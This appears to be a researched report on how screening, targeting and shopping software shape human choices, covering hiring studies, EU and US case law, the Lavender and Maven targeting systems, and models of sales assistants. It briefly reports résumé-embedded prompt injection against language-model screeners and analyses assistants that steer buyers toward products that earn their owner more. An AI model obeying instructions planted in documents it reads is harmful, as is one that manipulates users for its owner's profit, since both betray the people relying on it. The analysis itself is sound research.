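How the software is asked to judge applicants also affects who reaches the list. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four large language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, asking for the judgement in six ways. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail. When the models compared two applicants, the order of the résumés affected which one they chose. Applicants could also influence the result by writing instructions to the AI into their résumés. These worked about 96 per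 cent of the time in the least protected set-up, but less than 6 per cent when the system clearly separated résumé text from the employer's rules.

### How much the screen decides

The best data on exclusion come from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4.2 million applications that the company handled between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how people picked at random from its database played. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

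On average, the software did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, since positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. That is probably right for most positions but not all, because employers used the recommendations differently. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers with fewer applications shortlisted between 18 and 31 per cent of people in the bottom half of the ranking.

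Four per cent of the people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them. If every application had an independent 41.8 per cent chance of failing, the figure would be about 0.02 per cent. Some of this gap must come from stricter positions and weaker applicants. But 42 of the models served more than one company, so an applicant who failed at one company also failed at the others using the same model. Pymetrics also reused a person's game results for 330 days.

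Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model and found that each would have got at least one recommendation, including the people who got none from the positions they applied to. Applicants would need to apply to 25 positions each to bring the share with no recommendations below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the idea that when firms share an algorithm, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all. Suppose two firms use the same ranking and each hires one person. The first firm takes the top applicant, so the second takes the runner-up. The same number of people end up without a job as if the firms had used different rankings, although they may be different people. This argument works well for firms that work their way down a ranking, but not for firms that use a fixed cut-off.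 Someone who scores 0.45 when the cut-off is 0.5 stays below it however many others find jobs.

Screening software excludes candidates less firmly if recruiters can easily look beyond its list, as they can at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters see 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy, but they may skip the recommendations and search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Recruiters skipped the recommendations for 37 per cent of them.

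Kaya and Bogers compared the share of available women who were selected with the share of available men who were selected, using a ratio where 1 means parity. If Jobindex had simply contacted the people at the top of the software's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.85 when they looked at it and then searched for themselves. When recruiters did both, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates from the list and 0.88 for those they found afterwards.

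The study didn't assign vacancies to the two methods at random, so the 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect different kinds of jobs. A ratio below 1 also doesn't prove unfair treatment, since the share of women who suited each job may have differed from the share of men. Still, recruiters would have reached noticeably fewer women from the software's list alone than they did with access to the whole database.

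### What a different selection rule would change

A researcher can measure the screen's effect by keeping the applicants and the number of interviews fixed and changing only the rule for choosing whom to interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) did this in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters had rejected 95 per cent of applicants on the résumé alone, and 90 per cent of its interviews didn't lead to a hire.

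Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, and had them choose among those from January 2018 to April 2019. The first used supervised learning, the standard method, and picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance that the company would hire them after an interview. The second also gave credit for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × uncertainty

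The uncertainty is larger for people whose backgrounds are unusual in the company's records. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 0.20 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and another has 0.15 with 0.08. The standard algorithm ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring algorithm scores them at about 0.24 and 0.31, so it ranks the second higher, then learns from the interview's outcome. If an algorithm never selects unusual applicants for interviews, it gets no data showing that it underrates them.

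| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both algorithms seem to have picked people the company was much more likely to hire. But one gave Black and Hispanic applicants nearly six times the share of interviews that the other did, even though both chose from the same applicants and filled the same number of places. Whoever chooses the algorithm can therefore greatly change who gets an interview without telling recruiters to favour anyone.

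The rules also ranked individual applicants differently. Li and colleagues compared the standard algorithm with a model of the recruiters' preferences, using applicants who had been interviewed. Of the applicants in either top quarter, only 13 per cent were in both, close to the roughly 14 per cent expected from two random draws. The company hired 18 per cent of those in only the algorithm's top quarter and 7 per cent of those in only the recruiter model's.

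These algorithms never ran live, and nobody knows whether the company would have hired people it didn't interview. Li and colleagues estimated this in part from the results of similar applicants who did get interviews. The estimate would be wrong if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't record. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check this by comparing strict and lenient recruiters. The pass rate of a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency was 50 per cent higher than that of one at the 25th. If recruiters were good at spotting weak applicants, the people strict recruiters chose for interview should have been stronger, but the company was no more likely to hire them.

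This is good evidence that the algorithms predicted the company's choices better than its recruiters did, but weaker evidence that the algorithms found better workers. A person counted as hired if the company's interviewers liked them and they accepted the job, so the algorithms may have learned the interviewers' prejudices along with their good judgement. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a few of the people hired.

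### Following the software's recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues measured how much people follow recommendations by showing them every applicant and changing only the recommendations. They recruited 528 people online, few of whom had much hiring experience. Each participant read five résumés for a job and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. These four had similar qualifications, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants did one round without recommendations and three with recommendations the researchers had made up.

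For high-status jobs such as construction manager, participants who saw no AI recommendations picked mostly white applicants 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent when the simulated AI recommended only the white applicants, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the others. When the AI had a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked résumés, it favoured white applicants 74 per cent of the time and participants did so 75 per cent of the time.

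Results were similar for low-status jobs such as housekeeper. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor. People who took a test of their unconscious associations before choosing were about 13 per cent more likely to pick applicants who went against the usual stereotypes.

These figures probably overstate how far people would follow bad advice, because the four qualified applicants were about equally good. A participant who had to leave one out had no strong reason to disagree with the AI. An experiment in which the AI recommended clearly worse applicants would better measure how much following its advice harms the employer. But equally good applicants are common in real hiring, and a small bias that decides every tie can greatly affect who gets the jobs.

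Following the software can also improve recruiters' choices. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which some recruiters saw only résumés and résumé scores, while others also saw a report on an interview conducted by an AI. Of the people shortlisted by recruiters with the report, 46 per cent passed a final interview in which the interviewer didn't know how they had been chosen, compared with 29 per cent for the other recruiters. The margin of error on this 17.5-point difference runs from roughly 1 to 34 points. The recruiters with the report picked people with weaker résumé scores but stronger skills in the AI interview, so here the software helped them notice people whom a résumé screen would have missed.

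Recruiters mostly say they are in charge. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. One asked, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Another said she didn't necessarily have to double-check whom the AI had filtered out. A third said she could "almost blindly" forward the 15 per cent of applicants an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was responsible for the result.

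The recruiters' accounts show how following the software's recommendations can exclude applicants. A recruiter who can open rejected applications with one click can undo the software's choice, but this helps those applicants only if she looks. Some of the recruiters also used AI to write the job description and the interview questions, which can narrow the field before anyone applies. Surati and colleagues interviewed only people who already used these tools, so the interviews show that this happens but not how often.

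### A credit score that counts as a decision

If the software drops an applicant and a recruiter never looks, it isn't obvious who made the decision. The European Union's highest court faced this question about credit scores in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and gives the figure to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had used them, it told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

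The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The article applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The court read "decision" broadly and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low.

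The court wanted to close a gap in protection. The regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. If the court had treated the lender as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman this information. The lender might have owed it, but lenders usually didn't have it because SCHUFA kept its method secret.

Under the ruling, such a score is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the score relies on a contract or consent, the person also has the right to have a human step in, to state their own view and to contest the decision. The court sent the case back to Germany to decide whether German law authorised the scores.

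The ruling concerned loans, but the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. In the hospital's case, the argument that Article 22 applies is strongest for the 240 people below the cut-off, because the score alone ended their applications. It is weaker for the 20 on the list, if the recruiter really reads their applications. A recruiter who always interviews the five people marked "strong match" would be drawing strongly on the software, even though a human makes the final choice.

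The court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in case C-203/22, about an Austrian credit check. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's rights.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the cases in which companies may use fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. These changes would make automated decisions easier for companies to justify, but the proposed wording doesn't reverse the court's view that a score can count as an automated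 decision.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American case is about whether a software maker can be liable for screening that employers do with its product. According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

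Mobley's claim relies on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. American law against job discrimination applies to employers and their agents. Mobley argues that Workday became the employers' agent when they gave it the job of screening applicants.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported this theory, and Judge Rita Lin let it proceed in 2024. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), she did so partly to avoid a loophole in liability. The European court reasoned similarly, since in both cases each company could otherwise have blamed the other. But the American case is about who is liable for discrimination, whereas the European one is about who owes the person an explanation.

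In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that she saw a common policy in the use of Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen people. The month before, President Trump had told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. That order directs federal agencies and doesn't stop private plaintiffs like Mobley from bringing disparate impact claims.

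Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts had taken that view, according to HR Dive. Lin allowed the claims anyway, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal before the end of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Two disputes over who could sue Workday together were unresolved in late 2026. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that plaintiffs asked in September for a class action, with a hearing set for March 2027. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

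According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the plaintiffs object to three separate tools built by two companies, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group. Applicants would find it hard to prove on their own that the AI had scored them, since a rejection email rarely explains how the employer reached its decision.

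Workday has a point about the differences between customers, and records from another company's software, pymetrics, show why they matter. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones. The ratio of 0.90 is above 0.8, the level below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. An average over all customers can hide discrimination in particular jobs, which can make a claim against the software as a whole harder to prove.

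### Whether a human makes the final decision

Employers give much the same reply as Workday. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson, who led the experiment on biased recommendations, cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they didn't reject anyone without human review. The survey relies on organisations' own accounts, and "review" could mean reading an application or approving 360 rejections with one click.

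If a person reads every application, the reply that a human makes the decision is a good answer to the concern that software excludes applicants, but not to the concern that the person follows its recommendations. If the person reads only the shortlist, the reply is true of the 20 people on it but not of the 360 whom the software removed. The employer may still be responsible for those rejections, because it bought the software and may have set the cut-off. But that only means the employer helped the software maker compose the list, not that anyone judged those applicants.

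Employers can fairly point out that recruiters excluded people long before they had software. The recruiters Li and colleagues studied rejected 95 per cent of applicants without meeting them, and were worse than the algorithms at predicting whom the company would hire. Li and colleagues also cite research in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. But one model can reject the same person at several companies, whereas a bad recruiter affects only the vacancies they handle.

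An employer could test its own screen with little extra work. The hospital could add two randomly chosen people from the 360 to each list of 20, without telling the recruiter which two they are. By the invented figures, about 7 per cent of the added people would be good, so over 50 vacancies the hospital would find roughly seven good applicants whom the software had removed and the recruiter would not otherwise have seen.

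## Military systems that propose targets and courses of action

Software can now propose military targets and plans much faster than a staff can examine them, so officers who approve targets may have only seconds for each one.

A proposed target list names people, buildings or vehicles that a force might attack. An officer accepts or rejects each entry, so each is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, like a school budget put to Oregon voters. Proposed courses of action are alternative plans for the same task, such as taking a bridge, and a commander picks one of them.

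Staff officers traditionally draft courses of action themselves. They work out what the task requires, write two or three substantially different plans, consider how the enemy might respond to each, and compare them for risk, speed and cost. The commander chooses one, combines parts of several, or sends the staff back for more. The staff can get its favourite chosen by putting two poor plans beside it, but the commander can ask the officers what else they considered and why they dropped it. If software drafted the plans, there may be nobody in the room who can answer.

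### Lavender and the Israeli army's denial

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. According to the officers, the program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the features of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for other people who shared them. Anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target.

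At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people, but the number depended on the threshold officers set. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described constant pressure to find more targets and said that on days with too few, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program also marked police officers and civil defence workers. When the number of attacks fell, another officer decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets to their homes.

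According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was male.

If a tenth of the whole list was wrong, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The error rate would rise whenever officers lowered the threshold, because that adds people the program rated less likely to be militants. In a hypothetical example, a high threshold marks 20,000 people, of whom 90 per cent are militants, and a lower one adds 10,000, of whom 60 per cent are militants. Lowering the threshold triples the number of mistakes, from 2,000 to 6,000, and doubles the error rate, from 10 to 20 per cent.

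The Israeli army (IDF) denies the main points. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an assessment of the expected harm to civilians for each one.

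Both accounts of the checks could be partly true, since officers in a hurry may skip a check that a directive requires. The army's denial that it has software to predict who is a militant is hard to believe. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an army data science and AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, which the army had used in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed that people take the decisions. The lecture predates the war, so it can't confirm the 20 seconds or the 37,000, which rest on the officers' testimony. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, cautions that nobody can fully verify such claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

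### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an officer uses it. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. The officer selects one and compares the weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these weapons. The officer then orders the strike from the same screen. Software can therefore produce both the list of targets and the list of ways to strike them.

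Maven also includes large language models, which until now have been Anthropic's Claude. A former chief technology officer of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* summarises a *Washington Post* report that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, with precise coordinates and an order of priority, so it may not have proposed every target the military struck. After a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, accounts spread that treated Claude as the centre of the operation. Defense One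 (2026) objects to these accounts because Claude is one part of a larger system.

Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 a day with them. She also described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, but it resembles that of recruiters who follow their software's recommendations.

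It is unclear whether the software has made strikes more or less accurate. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi found no evidence that harm decreased in Somalia after Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 in the two years before its arrival to 153 in the two years after, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to data from the monitoring group Airwars cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

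At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly two-thirds of the increase came from striking more often and a third from more civilian deaths per strike. AI did not necessarily cause either part. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which changed the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. When asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Without records of AI use, nobody can make Dahl's comparison for these strikes.

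### How many minutes each proposal gets

If R people review proposals for H hours a day, and the system makes N proposals a day, then

minutes per proposal = 60 × R × H ÷ N

Suppose 20 people do nothing but review for ten hours a day, and a proper check of the evidence takes 30 minutes.

| Proposals a day | Minutes for each | Share that could get a 30-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30 | 100% |
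| 1,000 | 12 | 40% |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 4% |

The middle two rows use Manson's figures for Maven. The last row uses ten hours at 1,000 targets an hour, a rate that small teams might reach according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The number of reviewers is an assumption. Maven has tens of thousands of users, and 250 full-time reviewers could spend half an hour on each of 5,000 proposals.

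A force with 20 reviewers for 5,000 proposals must spend less time on each or leave most unread. If it reads only the 400 the software ranks highest, the ranking determines what happens to the other 4,600. If it spends less time on each, review becomes a formality once reviewers have too little time to find anything that would change the decision. The time needed might be an hour for one target, while a few seconds may be enough for another, such as a tank in an open field.

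Ten officers working ten hours a day could check Lavender's 37,000 names in about two days at 20 seconds each, but would need 185 days at 30 minutes each. The number of names alone doesn't explain why the checks were so short, though. B. checked "dozens" of targets a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. He could have spent ten minutes on each of 60 targets in a ten-hour shift, although he probably had other duties. B. said the checks became so short because officers found that the system was usually right. More reviewers might therefore have made the same brief check on fewer names each.

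The results of a review depend on what reviewers check as well as how long they spend. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and all the targets are men except five of the wrong ones. If reviewers check only that each target is a man, they reject those five and approve 995 targets, 95 of them wrong. If they instead read the evidence, catch 80 of the mistakes and wrongly reject 45 of the 900 correct targets, they approve 875 targets, 20 of them wrong.

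Checking a proposed target's sex lowers the chance that a wrong proposal is approved by 5 percentage points, while checking the evidence lowers it by 80. These changes in probability are values of Dahl's M (−0.05 and −0.8). An army could estimate M by planting wrong targets in an exercise, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command among its testers' requests.

### Whether approving a strike is control

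Armed forces respond to concerns about these systems by pointing to the person who approves their proposals. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, promised in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! Retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them.

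The case for this view is stronger than its critics usually allow, because much of the work that the software replaces was never judgement. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has estimated that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match a famously efficient targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had over 2,000. If Cukor's estimate applies to that cell, its 2,000 people did about as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people who only analyse would then have a third as much time to analyse each target. That is still a large cut, but the headcounts alone would suggest a cut to a hundredth.

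People also make bad decisions without software. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief can distort judgment, but a statistical method can also apply a bad definition. According to a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender, the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. An officer who only sees a name and hears a man's voice can't discover this problem. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

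The right to reject also doesn't let an officer choose options missing from the list, such as watching a man for another week instead of bombing his house, or attacking him away from his family. Another of Abraham's sources, A., recalled that the army bombed suspected militants at home "as a first option", and that the system was built to look for them there. The software made this way of attacking easy to propose, and the officers approving each strike chose between it and doing nothing. Doing nothing was unattractive to officers because commanders wanted more targets, and the family in the house, who had the most to lose, had no veto.

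People, not the machine, were in charge. Experts quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* hold that the deaths in Gaza result from concerted human decisions, and Abraham's evidence supports them. People chose the threshold and, according to two of his sources, decided that killing up to 15 or 20 civilians was acceptable for each junior militant. But the person who approves a given strike may decide very little. The people who set the threshold had far more influence over who died, and a rule that requires someone to approve every strike doesn't require anyone to examine their decisions.

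Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon was partly about a similar distinction. The company wanted to keep terms that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons. A weapon that fired only after an officer clicked "accept" would presumably comply, however quickly the officer clicked.

### Choosing among plans that software wrote

Plans are harder to compose than target lists, and the evidence on them comes from exercises. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in an experiment called DASH-2, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Air Force rated the solutions as accurate as people's. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that not all of the plans would work and that a person would still have to make sure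 they were viable.

Checking the plans one company produces in an hour would take 200 hours at two minutes each. A commander will read perhaps three of the 300 plans for a problem, so the person or system that picks those three has the power the staff used to have.

Results improved in the next experiment, DASH-3. The U.S. Air Force reported that software made plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. It also reported that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of people's plans. The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

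Even so, the gap is large. If each plan's chance of working were independent, there would be a 91 per cent chance that three plans from the best tool all worked, and an 86 per cent chance that at least one of three human plans did. With the human plans, the commander would still have to spot a workable one. The figures don't measure whether a commander who saw the plans chose better, or how different the plans were from each other, and three workable plans may be three versions of the same attack.

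The 2025 paper *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* describes software that keeps searching for better plans and can show results as it finds them. The paper leaves open how to group the results and how the commander should interact with the system. If a commander in a hurry takes the first acceptable plan, the choice will depend on the order in which the software finds the plans.

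The available evidence on officers' own judgement is mildly reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a survey experiment from May 2025 in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, made a decision in an imaginary target identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. It finds some evidence that the cadets had a better sense of when to rely on AI than 702 members of the public in nine countries. But the cadets were not choosing among plans, and no lives were at stake. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about how people behave under time pressure in a military hierarchy, where they may anchor on the system's answer.

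A January 2026 report from NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) found broad agreement that people need "meaningful human control" over military AI, but differing views on what that means in practice, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The summary of an STO symposium warns that attention to how people work with machines could again become the "first victim of speed", and calls for ways to measure control. Reasonable first measures would be the minutes reviewers spend on each proposal and the share of planted errors they catch.

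*Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre, describes a very small German test in which an AI agent made a limited air plan within 30 seconds and the commander could choose between human and AI plans. The human planners might have thought of something the agent overlooked. The article also suggests that planners could save time by using the AI plan as a baseline and adding the details. The commander might then see as many plans as before, but all of them could lack whatever the agent left out.

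## Shopping assistants that pick the products a buyer sees

A shopper who dislikes an assistant's suggestions can try another assistant, a search engine or a shop, while a commander who gets poor plans from military software can't switch to a competing product. Being able to switch should limit how far an assistant can steer shoppers toward products that earn its owner more.

### From a request to a handful of products

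Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a quiet vacuum cleaner for a small flat. Its shopping research feature, which OpenAI launched in November 2025, first asks about budget, colour, size, must-have features and who the item is for, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First*. OpenAI says the assistant then looks up details on the web and returns options that the buyer can refine. For simpler shopping questions, ChatGPT may also use what it remembers about the user, such as that they dislike clowns when they ask for a dog's costume, according to Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants*.

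Some of the products come from data that shops supply. OpenAI names Target, Best Buy and Wayfair among the retailers that have joined, and it already has product data from Shopify shops.

The assistant then has to search this pool. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a small version of this search for e-books. The software turned the details of each of the 5,495 books into a list of numbers, did the same with the chatbot's request, and returned the five books that matched best. A chatbot that searched once therefore received fewer than one book in a thousand. People who used the study's ordinary search page could browse 50 results.

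The owner's interests can enter at any of these steps. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, product results are separate from ads. The ads still draw on the conversation, however. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what a user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI is also testing advertiser-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an ad, according to the company's *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

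A shop has a more obvious interest in what its own assistant recommends. Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35 per cent more than those who didn't, according to The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. People with more to buy may be more likely to use Sparky, so the figure doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending.

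### Steering a buyer whose tastes are unknown

An assistant can steer a buyer with its questions as well as its suggestions. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, model an assistant that knows what each product earns for its owner but not what the buyer likes. The buyer doesn't know the products. Each question splits the products into groups, such as casual and fine-dining restaurants. The buyer learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. The assistant then asks another question about that group, and this repeats until one product is left. Choosing by the average is one of the three rules that Plott and Levine used to explain how people answer an agenda's questions. In the basic model, the assistant can't hide products and the buyer never leaves.

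The group with the highest average is always at least as good, on average, as all the remaining products, so the buyer never ends up with a product worth less than the average of the full list. For the chooser who values A to E at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 1, that average is 5.8, so the assistant can't sell D or E. If it knew the buyer's tastes, it could sell C by asking "C, or something else?", because C is worth 6 and the other four average 5.75. The possible outcomes are A, B and C, so the buyer loses at most 4 compared with getting A.

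This protection is weak in a catalogue full of poor products. If one product is worth 100 to the buyer, another is worth 3 and 98 others are worth 1 each, the assistant can sell the one worth 3 by asking the same kind of question.

Banchio and colleagues prove that the assistant needs only one kind of question, which asks the buyer to choose between one product and all the others. But it has to guess which product to offer first. In an invented example, two buyers are choosing among three pairs of headphones.

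| Headphones | Owner earns | Worth to Dana | Worth to Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | $8 | 0 | 6 |
| Z | $1 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant always offers X first, Dana takes it, because its value of 6 is higher than the average of 5 for the other two. Eli refuses X and then prefers Z to Y, so the owner earns $1 from him instead of $8. If the assistant always offers Y first, Eli takes it but Dana ends up with Z, and the owner earns $1 from her instead of $10. With any fixed order, the owner earns an eighth or less of what is possible from one of the two buyers. If the assistant instead offers X first 51 per cent of the time and Y first 49 per cent, the owner can expect about 56 per cent of the possible earnings from either buyer.

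In general, let πᵢ be what the owner earns from product i, πₙ the lowest of these earnings, and pᵢ the probability that the assistant offers i first. The best plan makes

pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × πₙ/πᵢ

equal for every product that the assistant might offer first. This figure is the share of the possible earnings that the assistant can count on, whatever the buyer's tastes. It is always above 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of products. With three products that means at least half, but with 50 the guarantee may be little more than 2 per cent. An assistant that remembers a user's past purchases can probably do better by using them than by randomising.

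In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. He argues that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, and that this is relevant to calls for full algorithmic transparency. But when the owner's and buyer's interests conflict, the fragility hurts the owner and helps the buyer. If Dana knew that the first suggestion was always the most profitable one, she could refuse X and get Z.

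Banchio and colleagues also prove that buyers never regret an earlier answer. Dana is content with X because all she learned about Z was an average over Y and Z, so her satisfaction is not evidence that the assistant served her well.

The buyer's freedom to leave limits the assistant much more. Suppose the buyer has an alternative elsewhere, whose value the assistant doesn't know, and leaves if nothing on the screen looks as good. The assistant then does best by mixing single suggestions with longer lists, so that every product has some chance of appearing. It shows more products to reduce the risk that the buyer leaves, just as a composer shows more options when unsure what voters will veto.

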